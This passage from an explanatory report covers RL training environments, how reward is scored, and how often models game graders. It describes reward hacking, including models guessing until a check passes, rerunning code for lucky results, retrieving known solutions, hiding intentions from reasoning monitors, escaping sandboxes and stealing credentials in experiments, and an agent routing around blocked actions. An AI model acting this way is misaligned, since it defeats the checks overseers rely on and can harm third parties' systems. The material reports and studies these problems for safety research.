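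Kabra and colleagues trained four small language models on about 55,000 of these questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of human-curated questions about real Wikipedia articles. After training only in the fictional worlds, the Qwen2.5-7B model improved from 16.2 to 35.4 out of 100 on FRAMES, a benchmark of difficult real-world questions. The human-curated questions gave better results on older benchmarks that drew on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. On newer benchmarks, their advantage shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Kabra and colleagues think that real articles let a model answer from memorised facts, while fictional ones force it to learn to search.

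This is good evidence that cheap, artificial worlds can teach a general skill. It is weaker evidence about Surge's product, because the human-curated data consisted of short factual questions rather than simulated workplaces designed by professionals. People also had to design the rules carefully. When Kabra and colleagues added questions that filtered people by rare attributes, the models learned to find the right article with a single search and stopped breaking questions into steps.

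No study yet seems to have trained the same model in both an expert-built workplace and a generated one. Mehta and colleagues left that kind of comparison to future work.

The companies that sell human expertise are also automating part of the job. A Surge AI job ad for an environment architect lists building "synthetic data generators" among the duties. Foody says that models can do much of the work of filling a data room, but that the tasks and their criteria still mostly require people.

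### Labs that build their own, and doubts about start-ups

Even if labs keep needing experts, they may not need to hire them through Surge. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been building substantially more in-house, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can also turn data from its own users into tasks. But outside suppliers "have the guys", as another founder put it, so they can staff a large project faster than a lab could recruit for it.

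Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, expressed stronger doubts on BG2Pod's *Inside OpenAI Enterprise* (September 2025). When the host asked for something to bet against, Wu chose the whole category of tools for building AI products and said he was "very short" on RL environments. He pointed to the number of competitors and said AI changes so quickly that the next generation of models may have no use for today's popular tool. His doubts were about start-ups, though, and he saw a lot of potential in reinforcement learning itself. Earlier in the conversation, one of the OpenAI managers said that customers who train models on their own tasks need very detailed knowledge of the work, which many start-ups get from experts in their field.

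Wu was right about the competition. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Investors were less worried than Wu. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune, a start-up backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had built hundreds of environments for leading labs. Mercor bought Deeptune four months later, which could mean that Deeptune's environments were valuable, or that a small company selling only environments found it hard to stay independent.

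## How success is scored and how a model can game the score

Chen told Rachitsky in the Lenny's Podcast interview that a model sometimes reaches the correct answer "in all these crazy ways". It may fail 50 times and then land on the right number more or less at random, or it may do something close to reward hacking. Checking only the final answer scores these attempts the same as competent work, because it leaves out the trajectory, the steps the model took to get there. Chen thinks this matters more as trajectories get longer.

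A lucky guess distorts training less than a trick that always fools the grader, because the trick is reinforced every time. Suppose a blind guess is right 5% of the time and careful work succeeds much more often. Training reinforces guessing in the few attempts where it succeeds and discourages it in the rest, so over many attempts the model should learn not to guess. But if the environment lets the model test each guess, at least one of 50 guesses in a single attempt will be right about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and the model will learn to keep guessing.

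Anthropic found a case much like Chen's while testing its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's safety report, reports that the model reran unchanged code to try to get a better measurement. The model's notes included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

### Chen's broader complaint about proxies

Chen also complains that AI companies train models towards the wrong goals, though he wasn't talking about environments in particular. He says the easiest way to climb LMArena, one of the public leaderboards he criticises, is to add bold text, double the emojis and triple the length, even if the answer becomes wrong. On Unsupervised Learning he called this "basically optimizing for clickbait".

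Chen worries about engagement for the same reason. He once spent half an hour going through 30 versions of an email with Claude, then realised that the email hadn't mattered much. He would have preferred a model that told him to send it and get on with his day. His slogan is "you are your objective function", meaning that what a company chooses to maximise shapes its model. He compares the choice to a parent deciding whether to aim for a high exam score or to raise a certain kind of person.

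Both complaints are about companies measuring something other than what they want, but they need different remedies. Whoever writes a profit-and-loss task usually knows what a good result is, so if the check is weak, a better one would fix the problem. A company that maximises time spent with its chatbot has chosen the wrong goal, so measuring that time more carefully won't help.

### How Corecraft calculates the reward

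Corecraft's reward, as decided by an LLM judge, is

*r = number of criteria met / number of criteria*

Mehta and colleagues give the example criterion that the response should identify a computer's power supply as too weak for its graphics card. They argue that narrow, factual criteria like this leave the judge little room for error, but they don't report how often the judge agreed with human graders.

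A model can also game narrow criteria. A reply that listed every common PC fault would probably mention the weak power supply and could earn the point. The task writer could prevent this by adding a criterion that the reply must not report faults the computer doesn't have.

The following example is invented. A customer's new PC keeps shutting down, the rubric has five criteria, and the model makes four attempts.

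| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Difference from the mean | Task passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the parts, compares their power ratings and finds the weak power supply | 1 | +0.3 | Yes |
| B | Guesses that the power supply is too weak and happens to be right | 1 | +0.3 | Yes |
| C | Finds the fault but leaves out the price and delivery date of a replacement | 0.6 | −0.1 | No |
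| D | Blames the graphics card and meets only the criterion about tone | 0.2 | −0.5 | No |

The mean reward is 0.7. A and B would still have equal scores after GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, so training reinforces the lucky guess as much as the careful diagnosis.

Attempt C earns partial reward even though the task counts as failed. Training slightly discourages it here because the other attempts did better on average. If the rewards had been 0.6 for C and 0.2 for each of the other three, C would have been 0.3 above the mean of 0.3. Partial credit can therefore reinforce a reply that leaves the customer without a price.

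A different training algorithm wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The related methods REINFORCE and CISPO depend on a useful reward signal just as GRPO does (AI Engineer, 2026, summarising a talk by Will Brown), so they couldn't separate A from B either.

### Whether Surge follows Chen's advice

Chen's advice to pay attention to trajectories implies that Surge should try to tell A from B. The Corecraft paper doesn't make clear whether Surge does. Mehta and colleagues write in their description of the training that the judge evaluates the final response, but in the caption to a diagram of the same process they write that it evaluates completed trajectories. They also write that the rubrics "explicitly penalize inefficient information retrieval, incomplete results, and missed alternatives".

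A judge could often spot incomplete results and missed alternatives from the final response alone. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. It received the maximum of ten results and reported them as the full list. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 priced a PC by adding up its parts without checking whether the shop sold the same PC ready-built for less. Both mistakes would lead to a wrong answer, but inefficient searching doesn't have to, since a model could write the same reply after thirty searches as after three.

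The reward formula has no term for the number of steps, the time taken or the cost. Inefficiency could lower the reward only if a rubric had a criterion about it and the judge could see the tool calls. The example criterion in the paper's description of the reward is about what the response says. Surge probably rewarded the outcome, but graded it in more detail than a single pass-or-fail check would.

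If the judge did see only the response, it also couldn't confirm a model's claim that it had processed a return. Checking the shop's records would show whether the model had processed it.

Surge studied trajectories to find common failures and to see what training had changed. That fits Chen's advice, but it doesn't change what the model was rewarded for.

Training also made the model take more steps. On Toolathlon, the outside test of long tasks, the average rose from 27.9 turns to 33.2, or about 19%. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as greater thoroughness, with the model making extra calls to check its work. They may be right, since it also passed more tasks. But a reward that ignores the number of steps gives a model no reason to avoid pointless ones, and the average doesn't show whether the extra steps were useful. Surge could find out by counting how many of the extra calls led to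 new information or a correction.

### Scoring the steps as well

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticised outcome rewards more harshly in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He objected that training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only one number to learn from. He still considers RL better than the imitation that came before it, partly because a model can discover solutions no human would have thought of.

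The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why developers don't use process supervision, which scores each step instead. Karpathy replied that it is hard to assign credit automatically to a half-finished solution. Many labs try this with LLM judges, but he said a model trained against such a judge for long enough will almost certainly find ways to fool it.

Karpathy gave an example from a project in which a judge scored a model's maths solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the judge was rating solutions as certainly correct when they began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that nonsense, but he expects the new judge to have other weaknesses.

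That judge was scoring whole solutions, so his warning applies to Corecraft's reward too. Surge's model also improved on Toolathlon, which scores a task by running checks on the result, and this is some evidence that the model didn't just learn to fool its judge. But Surge trained for only one pass through its tasks, and Karpathy expects the problem to worsen with longer training. Scoring each step would require a judge to make many more decisions per attempt, giving the model more chances to find a mistake.

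Step scores may also penalize unusual but sound methods. In a task about a faulty monitor, Mehta and colleagues say the best approach was to look up the customer's order before searching the help articles. If a rubric rewarded that sequence, a model that used an error code in the customer's message to go straight to the right article would lose marks. Chen said he sometimes wants a model to reflect on its work and sometimes wants it to get the answer in one go, so the same rule wouldn't suit every task.

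A fixed penalty for each step would discourage Chen's 50 failed tries, but it would also favour guessing over checking. Suppose that in the invented example above, each tool call reduced the score by 0.01. If the careful attempt A used eight calls and the lucky attempt B used three, A would score 0.92 and B 0.97.

Punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also backfire. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It discusses monitors that help developers detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. But when developers make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

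It may often be safer to ask for better evidence in the final answer. In the invented example, a sixth criterion could require the answer to state the power supply's rating and how much power the graphics card needs. Attempt B would then fail that criterion unless the model had looked up both numbers, and the judge wouldn't have to decide which route was best. Developers could still read a sample of trajectories to find tasks that need fixing.

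### How often models cheat

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One researcher said a model might look up a solution online, or find the fix for a bug in a later version of the code that the task's author had left in the repository. A founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. The duties in Surge AI's advertisement for an environment architect include "mitigating reward hacking" and "trace audits" (which presumably involve checking trajectories). None of this shows how often models cheat or how well Surge prevents it.

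Several groups tried to measure the problem in 2026, and Cursor's evidence best supports Chen's point about trajectories. According to Rogero, the company had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. All of the successful attempts had passed the benchmark's own checks, so the difference was visible only in the trajectories.

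*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine learning tasks and tested seven leading agents. The agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, and often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Prompting them about validity reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The paper describes its result as a lower bound on how often agents will cheat when they can, but the result is weak evidence of how often they cheat in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a shortcut.

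Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used multi-step tasks, such as processing data and making programs run faster. It compared closely related models and found that RL training was associated with more reward hacking. According to Rogero, the paper also found that in 72% of the cases where models cheated, their written reasoning explicitly justified it, and that some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

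Instructions not to cheat seem to have a limited effect. In a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original prompt and in 70% when told "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

It is unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse. Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. But in June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. Rogero also found mixed evidence on whether stronger models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, but stronger models cheated less on another coding benchmark, SpecBench.

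Most of these tests involved code or data. Models may cheat less often in a simulated shop, which offers fewer ways to tamper with the grader. Or developers may notice the cheating less often, because a persuasive but wrong email is harder to catch than a program that skips its tests.

### Effects beyond the training tasks

A model that learns to cheat in training may also behave badly elsewhere. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's RL environments that they knew to be hackable, to approximate a real training run in which Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

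The model learned to cheat on the training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it then broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same simulations.

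The model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a harmful way to earn a high reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This good behaviour makes the problem harder to detect, because an ordinary safety test might not include anything the model would treat as a score to maximise.

The simulations resembled real events. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on a test. Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training could plausibly have contributed to recent incidents like this. Their experiment shows what can happen when a developer deliberately trains a model on flawed environments, but it doesn't show how many such flaws it would take to have a similar effect in a normal training run.

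*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a milder result. The model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become more malicious in general. It mostly sought reward where reward was fairly easy to get. Both experiments produced a model that pursues scores when it can see how to get them, and they differ mainly in how much harm the model would do in the process.

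A developer can't always detect this tendency from a model's answers, because the correct answer is usually also the one the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 to hold different beliefs about what users and developers want and what the grader rewards, then tested what the model did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what it believed the grader rewarded, and did so more as its original training progressed.

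Developers have some partial remedies. Making environments harder to exploit generally reduces cheating, although agents may look for other ways to cheat. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it is following instructions when it cheats. This seems to limit the wider effects of reward hacking on the model's behaviour, but nobody fully understands why, and it doesn't work in every case.

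Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.
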